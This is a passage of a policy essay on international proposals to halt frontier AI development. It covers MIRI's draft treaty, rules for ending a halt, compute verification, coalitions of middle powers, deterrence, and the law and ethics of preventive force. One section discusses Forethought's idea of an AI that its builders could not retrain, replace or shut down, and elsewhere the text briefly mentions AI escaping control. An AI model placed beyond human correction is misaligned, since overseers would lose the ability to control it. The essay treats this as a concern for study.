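The draft would prohibit any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller runs would not need approval. Developers could train existing models further with up to 10²³ operations.

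Each member would have 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them to enforce these limits. The rule would cover any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods can replace computing power. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose training much more effective or much cheaper, ways of spreading training across many sites, and the design of better AI chips. Members would have to stop their citizens from funding, teaching or publishing research that the draft bans outright. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling could continue, and people could keep using today's chatbots.

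Everyone would be under the same limits, but they would start from unequal positions. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and nearly all the computing power for such work is American or Chinese. The owners of these models could keep using them, while an Indian company could not lawfully train an equal. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for strict numerical limits. That treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of warships, whereas the draft would not make anyone delete a model. MIRI's reason is that many developers have published their models' weights, which nobody could recall. The Indian company can download those models, which reduces the inequality.

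### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and they would decide by consensus. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto them. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

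The same two governments would decide when to resume, because the agreement has no end date and only the Council can amend it. Other members could recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the division that classifies research. Any member could also report a suspicion about another and request an inspection. But the Council must approve inspections, and if approval requires consensus, either of the two governments could block an inspection of its own country's laboratories.

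MIRI defends the arrangement by arguing that it reflects where the power lies, since no halt could work without the United States and China, and that a small council can respond quickly. The Council could admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", which describes the Netherlands or South Korea much better than Peru.

Excluded states would also join late. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes a possible path to adoption. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. Other countries would join once the two had a text.

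An excluded state that mainly fears extinction would gain far more from this draft than from any of the oversight arrangements of autumn 2026. The draft would do much less for a state that objects to depending on foreign governments, because the United States and China could together raise the limit to any level. They would also have the most to gain from raising it, since they are home to nearly all frontier developers.

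### Who could end the halt

Whoever decides when a halt ends can bring back the risk by ending it or withhold the benefits by prolonging it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the terms for ending earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties sets out how to tell that it has achieved its purpose and can lapse. Their clauses on ending mostly deal with members that want to leave early.

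Finke imagines that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI, and he compares seven rules for relaxing the cap. A fixed time limit is easy to apply, but it may expire before the danger has lessened, and companies could spend the time preparing to race. A rule based on progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough. If the cap were relaxed after a period without AI incidents, anyone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident. If governments relaxed the cap only after forming a joint global AI project, a state whose membership was essential could prolong the halt by staying out.

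None of the seven rules requires the consent of the people at risk, so those who want a halt until there is broad consent still have to work out how the halt would end.

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The signatories would have to approve the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. Finke doesn't explain what happens if they can't agree on whether to extend it, but the halt would presumably lapse.

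| Rule | Who can end the halt | Who can prolong it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China together | Either of them |
| Finke's proposal, if it lapses without agreement | Any signatory, by refusing an extension | All signatories together |
| A treaty with no rule on ending or leaving | All members together | Any member |
| The Washington Naval Treaty's rule | Any member, by giving notice after a minimum term | No member alone |

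Under the general law of treaties, if a treaty has no rule on how it ends, its members can normally end it only by unanimous consent. A halt treaty without such a rule would therefore give a state such as Bolivia a veto over resuming AI development, but it could also let one stubborn government deny everyone else the benefits of resuming. The Washington Naval Treaty had the opposite weakness, because a single member could end it for all the others. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

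Finke's proposal would suit a permitted state that wanted to resume, since it could wait five years and then refuse to extend the halt. It might be able to resume sooner, because any signatory could withdraw on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events. Finke also assumes that no signatory could physically stop another's training run, so a great power would keep its word mainly to protect its reputation. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, and it is less than the six months that the International Law Commission's articles allow exposed states just to answer a notice about a hazardous activity.

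However, states outside the agreement would have something to bargain with. Finke includes the right to withdraw because one of them might catch up, and he would omit that right if none had a realistic chance of doing so. By signing, a country such as India would remove the main reason for letting the United States and China withdraw.

NATO's members and China have about 30% of the world's people. Finke considers this scenario pessimistic and thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign, but most excluded states can't host it. A treaty could give them a part in the decision by making the limits harder to relax than to tighten. The Council could tighten them quickly, but relaxing them would require the approval of both the Council and three-quarters of all members. The United States and China would keep their vetoes but could no longer restart development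 by themselves.

### Secret projects

A government might sign the treaty and then build in secret. MIRI thinks inspectors and intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects difficulty below 100. But the draft treaty sets the limit at 16. The gap between Epoch AI's high and low estimates of the chips smuggled into China is equal to about 80,000 groups of 16 chips.

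MIRI's proposal also relies on people to reveal hidden AI development. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors would interview some of them, and member states would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. These measures could work well against a company that has to recruit openly, but they seem less likely to expose a military project in a country that imprisons people who talk to foreigners.

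A halt can reduce the risk even if some cheating goes undetected. Suppose one state was certain to build in secret, with a 5% risk of catastrophe. The total risk would still be lower than the 9.75% from two open builders at 5% each. But a secret project has no outside testers and may be rushed, so its risk could be 20%. The halt would then reduce the total only if the chance of such a project was below about 49%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a poorly verified halt could leave excluded states in more danger than before, and with less warning.

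### Better algorithms

MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. It calculates that 16 H100s, the largest group a member could keep unmonitored, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. The table shows how long these chips would take to train a model if the trend continued despite the halt. The last column starts from 10²⁵ operations, which MIRI says GPT-4 was the first model to pass.

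| Years of further progress | Model that now takes 10²⁴ operations | Model that now takes 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 81 days | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 9 days | 90 days |
| 6 | 1 day | 10 days |

Neither of these models is a superintelligence, but the same trend would eventually bring more dangerous systems within reach of small groups. MIRI accepts that ordinary home computers might one day be powerful enough for such systems, and thinks it would be wrong to monitor those computers.

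The restrictions on research are meant to stop the trend, and the limits on computing should slow it too if researchers need large experiments to discover better methods. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. States outside the agreement could keep looking for such improvements, and MIRI concedes that over many years their work might cancel out the members' advantage in chips.

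If algorithms kept improving, governments would have to lower the limits just to keep the danger constant. Under the draft, any reduction lasting more than 30 days would need the approval of both the United States and China. Either could therefore weaken the halt by refusing to approve further reductions, and excluded states could only object. A halt intended to continue until safety is shown may therefore last only so long, and alignment researchers would have to finish their work before it became unenforceable.

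### States that would not sign

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to a state that stayed outside the agreement. MIRI also recommends banning imports of that state's AI services, and taking more forceful measures if it tried to build superintelligence. States that joined would get access to shared computing power for socially useful work, and poorer ones would receive technical help and pay less towards the cost.

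Critics can object that enforcement on these terms would restore the hierarchy a halt was supposed to remove. Washington and Beijing would decide who could have chips, and they could punish Kenya for a breach much more easily than each other. Other proposals have a similar problem. Sanders asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026). Miotti wants the United States and its allies to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

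Some states could also withdraw more easily than others. A member leaving MIRI's agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or destroy its larger groups of chips. The other members could probably hold Kenya to this, but perhaps only China could put serious pressure on the United States. MIRI mentions the option of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner withdrew. Hosting it would give some excluded states power over the permitted ones, but would also make the hosts a target.

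The pressure to join also weakens any claim that excluded states freely consented to the halt, since a government might sign to keep its hospitals from losing their supply of chips.

Supporters can answer that under the halt, the powerful states would give up what they forbid to others. In the nuclear system, by contrast, inspectors check that Kenya has no bomb while the United States keeps thousands. Unequal policing seems a smaller wrong than unequal danger, as long as the rule itself applies equally to every state. An excluded state should therefore worry about the draft's exceptions at least as much as about the seats on the Council. The technical body could authorise runs above the limit for purposes that its head considers safe, and foreign inspectors might have less access to sensitive sites, such as military ones. If the two governments used these exceptions generously, they would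 again be building frontier AI while everyone else refrained.

### People who would rather take the risk

Suppose most Kenyans want frontier development to continue because they hope for cures and faster growth. A halt would then impose a loss on them without their consent, and they could object to the governments that imposed it on the same grounds used against the permitted states. Polls don't rule this out. Finke finds plausible support for limits in the United States and Britain, but notes there is little data for most other countries.

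Building frontier AI and halting its development can both lead to deaths. Either choice also binds people who disagree with it, because nobody can accept the risk of frontier AI for themselves without imposing it on others.

That is also why the two cases are not fully symmetrical. A person who consents to a risk gives up her own protection but not her neighbour's. Suppose a mine wants to store unstable explosives beside a village of 100 people, and 60 of them agree because they want the jobs. Their agreement doesn't cover the other 40. If the 40 get their way, the 60 lose an income they had hoped for, but nobody has put their lives in danger. Similarly, a dying woman in Nairobi may give up her own claim not to be killed by an American laboratory's system, but that doesn't entitle her to make a farmer in Bolivia run the same risk for the sake of her cure.

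This argument will not persuade someone who counts only outcomes, since on that view a death for lack of a cure is as bad as a death in a disaster. But a short halt may be worthwhile even on that view. If superintelligence would prevent all deaths from its first day, a halt that removed a 5% risk of extinction would have to last between six and seven years before it lost as many lives as it saved. The actual loss would be smaller, because medical AI could continue to improve under rules like MIRI's. If the halt removed only part of the risk, however, the losses would overtake the gains sooner.

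Aguirre argues that people can still benefit after a delay. This matters a great deal for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help the woman in Nairobi if she dies during the second year. Under a permanent ban, her children would not benefit later either.

The objectors' claim also has limits. Most societies let a majority approve some risks that a minority would refuse, such as the risk from a power station, so the 40 villagers can't expect to block every hazard. If developers could show that the yearly risk of death from frontier AI was well below 1 in 10,000, Britain's limit for the public, a large majority in favour might reasonably prevail. At 1 in 1,000, the people who refuse have a much stronger case, whatever the majority wants.

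People who would rather take the risk can therefore fairly demand that any halt be temporary, that its supporters keep showing that the danger justifies it, and that their own governments have a vote on ending it. Finke's proposal has an end date but gives only signatories a vote. Under MIRI's draft, a Kenyan government that wanted to resume could only send a recommendation to Washington and Beijing.

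## What excluded states may do if the permitted states refuse

The United States and China can refuse to accept oversight, a veto or a halt. Even if the excluded states are entitled to one of these remedies, that doesn't justify using every available means to get it. A tenant can't burn down his landlord's house because the landlord won't repair a dangerous boiler, though he can complain to the council and, in some places, withhold rent.

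International law allows states to be unfriendly. A government can cancel a summit or stop buying a product without giving a reason, as long as it hasn't promised otherwise. It needs a legal justification to break a promise, such as a trade treaty, and a much stronger one to use force.

### Closing a market

Excluded states can begin by setting conditions for anyone who sells AI to their citizens, as the European Union does with its AI Act. The rules of the World Trade Organization limit such conditions but contain exceptions, including one for protecting human life. Some governments have used these exceptions to influence what foreigners do abroad. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted in 1998 that conservation could in principle justify the ban, but ruled against the United States for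 applying it unfairly. The United States corrected the unfair treatment and won in 2001. Brazil could perhaps use similar reasoning to refuse models from any developer that shut out independent evaluators, if it treated American and Chinese companies alike.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the time for such measures has largely passed. They worked, in his view, while officials could settle them with little public attention, but now a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government to fight it. He is probably right about rules that would stop a training run. Milder conditions have a better chance, since OpenAI and Anthropic both said in Sydney that they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents.

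The danger is small compared with that of the other options, though Washington might respond with tariffs. Such conditions, like the EU's AI Act, may not cover a model that its developer never releases.

### Withholding chips and machines

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could stop supplying the permitted states, which cannot yet make frontier chips without them. No general rule obliges one state to trade with another. When Nicaragua complained about an American trade embargo, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the embargo did not break the customary rule against intervention, though it did break a friendship treaty between the two countries. WTO rules restrict export bans but make an exception for essential security. The United States relies on that exception for its own chip controls, so it could not easily object to the Netherlands using it.

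*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) predicts that an embargo could delay American or Chinese AI programmes, but that both countries would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. The delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer. The embargo would have to cover both countries, or it would give one of them the lead. Since China already doesn't receive ASML's best chipmaking machines, most of the new pressure would fall on the United States.

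SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, warns that export controls aimed at particular states undermine the legitimacy of export controls in general. A rule denying chips to anyone who trains AI models above an agreed limit would therefore be easier to defend than one denying chips to Americans.

The suppliers are politically far from either. BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’* lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as members of the American supply-chain pact, so they would be turning the pact against its founder. The European Union has stayed out, and CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) notes that heavy unilateral pressure from the US adds to Europe's wish to depend less on US suppliers. Leicht calls using chip leverage "economically suicidal" but thinks governments might still try it if AI wrecked their economies or left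 them powerless.

### When a state may break its own obligations

A state can usually impose visa bans or cancel contracts without breaking international law. Other sanctions, such as freezing a foreign central bank's reserves or suspending a trade treaty, would normally be unlawful. The law of state responsibility sometimes permits them as countermeasures, which a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law.

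The International Law Commission set out the conditions in a separate set of articles, also completed in 2001. The injured state must first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights in the meantime. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and must end once the other state complies. The response may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

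A countermeasure must also respond to an earlier breach of international law. The United States has no existing obligation to accept a veto or a halt, so excluded states can't use countermeasures to force it to accept either. They could use them if the United States had failed to exercise due diligence, or had let a dangerous training run begin without assessing the risk to other countries. But no court has decided that the no-harm rule covers AI, and a state that takes countermeasures because it wrongly believes there was a breach is itself breaking international law.

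The response would also have to be proportionate. In 1989 Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia later diverted most of the river's flow into its own canal. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken its treaty but that Czechoslovakia's response was disproportionate. If the American breach was a failure to carry out a risk assessment, a total embargo might well be disproportionate too. An excluded state could answer that the Court must also consider the rights at stake, which here include its people's survival.

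### States that are not directly injured

Lawyers disagree about whether a state may take countermeasures over a breach that injured another state. Suppose the United States carelessly let an AI agent cripple Australia's hospitals. Australia could take countermeasures, but it is unclear whether Brazil could join in.

When a state breaks an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility let any other state take "lawful measures" to end the breach. The Commission chose this phrase to leave open whether those measures included countermeasures, because it found too little state practice to decide. Practice has grown since. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments that Russia had not attacked froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, though many avoided calling this a countermeasure. In 2019,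 Estonia's president said that states could take collective countermeasures against cyber operations, while France's government said that they could not.

The dispute matters less for human extinction than for lesser catastrophes, since every state could then claim to be injured in its own right.

The United States and China can each veto compulsory sanctions in the Security Council, so excluded states would have to rely on voluntary sanctions, whose effect depends on who takes part. If Bolivia suspended every agreement it has with the United States, it would hurt itself most and would not change what a Californian company trains next. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that states with the most advanced models may fear sanctions less over time, because their AI could help them replace the imports they lose.

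### The Vassal's Wager

Since a single country can do so little, most middle powers will be tempted to side with the United States or China. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The middle power gives up most of its freedom to act and hopes that its patron builds superintelligence first. For the wager to succeed, the patron must also keep control of the technology, avoid a devastating war with its rival, and then respect the middle power's sovereignty, although nobody could force it to.

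The middle power's wager succeeds only if all four of these things happen, so it can lose even if it picks the right patron. With invented chances of 50%, 90%, 90% and 80%, the wager would succeed about 32% of the time.

Chatham House takes a more favourable view of alliances. It describes the United Arab Emirates as a valued partner of the United States, "not a vassal state", because the country used its capital and energy to obtain advanced models and a place in the American data-centre network. A middle power can bargain well while its patron needs something from it, but a patron with superintelligence might not need Emirati money or energy.

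### A coalition against superintelligence

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed that middle powers form a coalition instead, without waiting for either the United States or China. Its purpose is to press all states into a system of limits and inspections such as the one in MIRI's draft. The agreement has four parts:

- Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to states outside the coalition, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
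- Penalties would rise as a state pursued more dangerous research outside the inspection system. Members would begin with tighter export controls and move through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.
- In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right of self-defence.
- Members would agree in advance which research triggers which penalty, and impose it together. Outsiders would know what to expect, and any retaliation would be spread across the whole coalition.

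The agreement would take effect only once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, a government could sign without bearing much of the burden or provoking Washington alone.

A coalition of rich countries could not activate the agreement by itself because it would not meet the population condition. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce roughly 30% of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. Adding India would raise their share of the population to 27%. Without India, they would need several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. This puts poorer excluded states in a good position to bargain over the agreement's terms.

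Conjecture and ControlAI expect each new member to encourage others to join, by making membership more useful and staying out more disadvantageous. Eventually the United States or China might join to damage the other, leaving it isolated as the last holdout. If this happened early enough, the remaining states would probably follow.

The two organisations acknowledge that timing is the weak point. Trade pressure might be enough while superintelligence seems distant, but a government that believes it is a few years from permanent dominance may accept almost any economic loss to get there. The coalition would then have to consider more extreme measures. Pressure might even speed up the race, because a state under embargo would have a new reason to finish quickly. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity between builders also reduces safety.

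Leicht credits the proposal with honestly describing what it would take to influence frontier development, but considers it politically impossible. He says it gives members no way to back out, and any member that defected would be richly rewarded. Washington could offer South Korea military protection and France access to models, while threatening Brazil with tariffs. Supporters have suggested heavy penalties for members that leave, but these may make governments hesitate to join. The coalition probably depends on leaders who believe that even an ally's superintelligence would end their country's independence, and few leaders have said anything like this.

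MIRI argues that an agreement can succeed without every state, provided its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. Middle powers could meet part of that condition through the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, but American and Chinese companies own most of the cloud computing.

### Forethought's strategy of access and leverage

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, recommends that middle powers start by cooperating with the United States. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. It says middle powers should give this help and insist on frontier AI in return, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

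To secure that access, they could host data centres, invest in the leading companies, and use AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. They would also need a believable alternative, which for Forethought means being willing to turn to China, and ultimately to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment instead. Access might keep them prosperous indefinitely, because much of AI's value depends on factories, workers and local knowledge, most of which are outside the United States.

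If the United States still seemed headed for total dominance, middle powers should first demand a slowdown. Forethought expects the United States might refuse, and that even a pause would only postpone the problem. So middle powers should also demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to help crush other countries. The United States could become as rich as it liked but could not use its AI to attack an ally or overthrow its government.

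That promise is hard to guarantee, because Americans could retrain the system, replace it or shut it down. To bind themselves completely, they would have to hand lasting political and military power to an AI, which Forethought admits might seem insane to them. Foreign inspectors would then have to judge whether people could ever take that power back, which Forethought likens to predicting the winner of a civil war. This safeguard against American domination would also worry anyone concerned about loss of control, because it relies on an AI that Americans cannot overrule.

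Forethought and the coalition's designers disagree about which danger comes first. The coalition would try to stop superintelligence, while Forethought would have middle powers help build it and protect themselves from whoever owns it. Forethought's plan requires much less of governments and benefits them sooner. But it does little about extinction risk unless Washington accepts the slowdown, and Bolivia lacks the chips and capital to follow the plan. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, go further towards accommodation and urge middle powers to compete at using frontier AI well in their governments and economies. A country that succeeds at this will be richer but just as exposed to a catastrophe in someone else's laboratory.

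### Could a future catastrophe count as an armed attack?

The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states, except in action that the Security Council authorises or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Because the permitted states can veto Security Council authorisation, an excluded state would have to rely on self-defence.

A training run seems hard to classify as an armed attack, because it involves no weapons and a developer that tries to prevent a disaster does not intend to attack anyone. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice asked whether missiles and mines had been aimed at American ships before it would consider them an armed attack. In most cases the developer would also be a private company, so the excluded state would have to show that the company's government was responsible.

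The requirement of imminence is a further obstacle. The traditional test comes from a British raid on an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain and the United States now favour a looser test, in which one factor is whether the state would have another chance to act. An excluded state could argue that nobody will be able to stop a superintelligence once it exists, so the last chance comes before its release. This argument is serious, but it addresses only the timing, and self-defence still requires an attack to prevent.

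Treating a mere probability of catastrophe as an armed attack would also make far too many uses of force lawful. Nuclear-armed states expose the whole world to a constant risk of mass death, so any of their neighbours could lawfully bomb them. A government alarmed by a foreign laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could likewise bomb the laboratory.

The case for self-defence is stronger if a government builds superintelligence in order to disarm its rivals, because the intent is hostile. Even so, states have been reluctant to treat building a weapon as an attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared Iraq would build a bomb, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

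Most cyber operations do too little damage to count as force. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that self-defence is irrelevant in such cases, but that other rules still restrict what a state may do to a rival's AI programme. Governments disagree about how strict those rules are. Britain, for example, doesn't accept that a cyber operation breaks international law just because it infringes another state's sovereignty, according to Lawfare.

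### Two proposals that claim more

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, claims a wider right of self-defence than the UN Charter's wording suggests. Article XII states that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member, and that self-defence may therefore require action before anyone has built it. A member could take "Protective Actions", including military ones, if it had credible evidence that any state or group was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

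The article requires such actions to be necessary and proportionate, and to limit harm to civilians where practical. A member could not use them to seize territory or change a government. It would have to explain publicly what it was doing and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review each action afterwards. MIRI thinks these terms should be explicit because they deter violations and make abuse less likely.

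Members could perhaps consent in advance to action on their own territory, but they could not give themselves a right to attack a state that never signed, because a treaty doesn't bind outsiders and the UN Charter overrides conflicting agreements. The coalition's self-defence clause has the same defect. MIRI's precedents are also weaker than they look, since they include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, whose legality many states and lawyers dispute. If the Council reviewed an attack by the United States or China, the attacker would be one of the two states judging it.

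Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that no great power would let a rival gain an overwhelming lead in AI, and that each would threaten to sabotage its rivals' most dangerous projects. They want governments to turn these threats into a stable system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Some critics consider such threats coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the real aggression is the bid for dominance, which "can be considered an act of war", and that sabotage would be a proportionate defence.

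Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because an attack would destroy only the AI project that a state would lose anyway by giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a rival towards less risky methods, and that fear of sabotage would give both sides a reason to accept inspections. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers protect their projects against everything short of missiles, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes, which it calls "dangerously unstable".

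Deterrence between the United States and China would give excluded states no more say than they have now, though most would bear the consequences if it failed. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and could in theory make threats of their own. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* recommends that European states announce in advance what they would not tolerate. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls such nuclear threats "exceedingly shaky". AI progress is gradual and hard to observe, whereas a nuclear strike is all or nothing, so a rival might reasonably doubt that France would start a nuclear war over one more training run.

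### The ethics of preventive force

An illegal act can still be morally right. Moral philosophers distinguish pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to begin, from preventive force, used against a danger that may appear later. Most accept pre-emptive force in some cases and distrust preventive force. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer allowed a state to strike first only if an enemy clearly intended to injure it and was actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. A reckless AI project might meet the last condition but not the first, because recklessness is not an intention to injure.

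Someone who thinks that recklessness is just cause for war must still show that force is necessary. Force isn't necessary while conditions on market access, sanctions or negotiation might work, and excluded states have hardly tried them. These states could object that such measures take years and that superintelligence may arrive sooner. But expert forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, so a government that went to war on the shortest forecast would quite probably be killing people needlessly.

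Force must also have a reasonable chance of success. An attack might delay a project, but it would not erase researchers' knowledge or copies of the models held elsewhere. The survivors would probably rebuild in secret and with greater urgency, as a state might after a raid on its nuclear programme. Excluded states would then know less about the danger than before.

Proportionality requires comparing the harm that force prevents with the harm it causes. An attack that lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives. Xia and colleagues estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 5 billion people. If the attack had more than a 1.6% chance of starting a war that deadly, it would be expected to kill more people than it saved.

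| Fall in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Chance of nuclear war that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 0.16% |
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 1.6% |
| 5 percentage points | 400 million | 8% |

The comparison leaves out everyone the attack itself would kill, and it counts only people now alive. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a higher risk of war to prevent extinction. But the first column is a guess about AI, while both permitted states certainly have nuclear weapons and have spent decades preparing to respond to an attack on their territory. Few governments could honestly claim that bombing one of them carries less than a 1.6% chance of nuclear war.

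Attacking a nuclear-armed state would endanger people in uninvolved countries, such as a farmer in Bolivia. Defenders of force can say that the permitted state is to blame for what follows because it created the danger. That may be a fair reply to its government, but it doesn't justify endangering the farmer. A person shot at in a crowded street may shoot back even at some risk to passers-by, but she may not throw a grenade into the crowd. An attack on a nuclear-armed state is closer to throwing the grenade.

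The farmer has not consented to this plan either. The proposed coalition could take effect with a fifth of the world's people, and its members would then decide whether to risk a war that might starve the other four-fifths. Those people could make the same objection to the coalition that its members make to the United States and China. The objection applies less strongly to economic pressure. An embargo could also escalate into war, but a government can lift it once it sees that happening.
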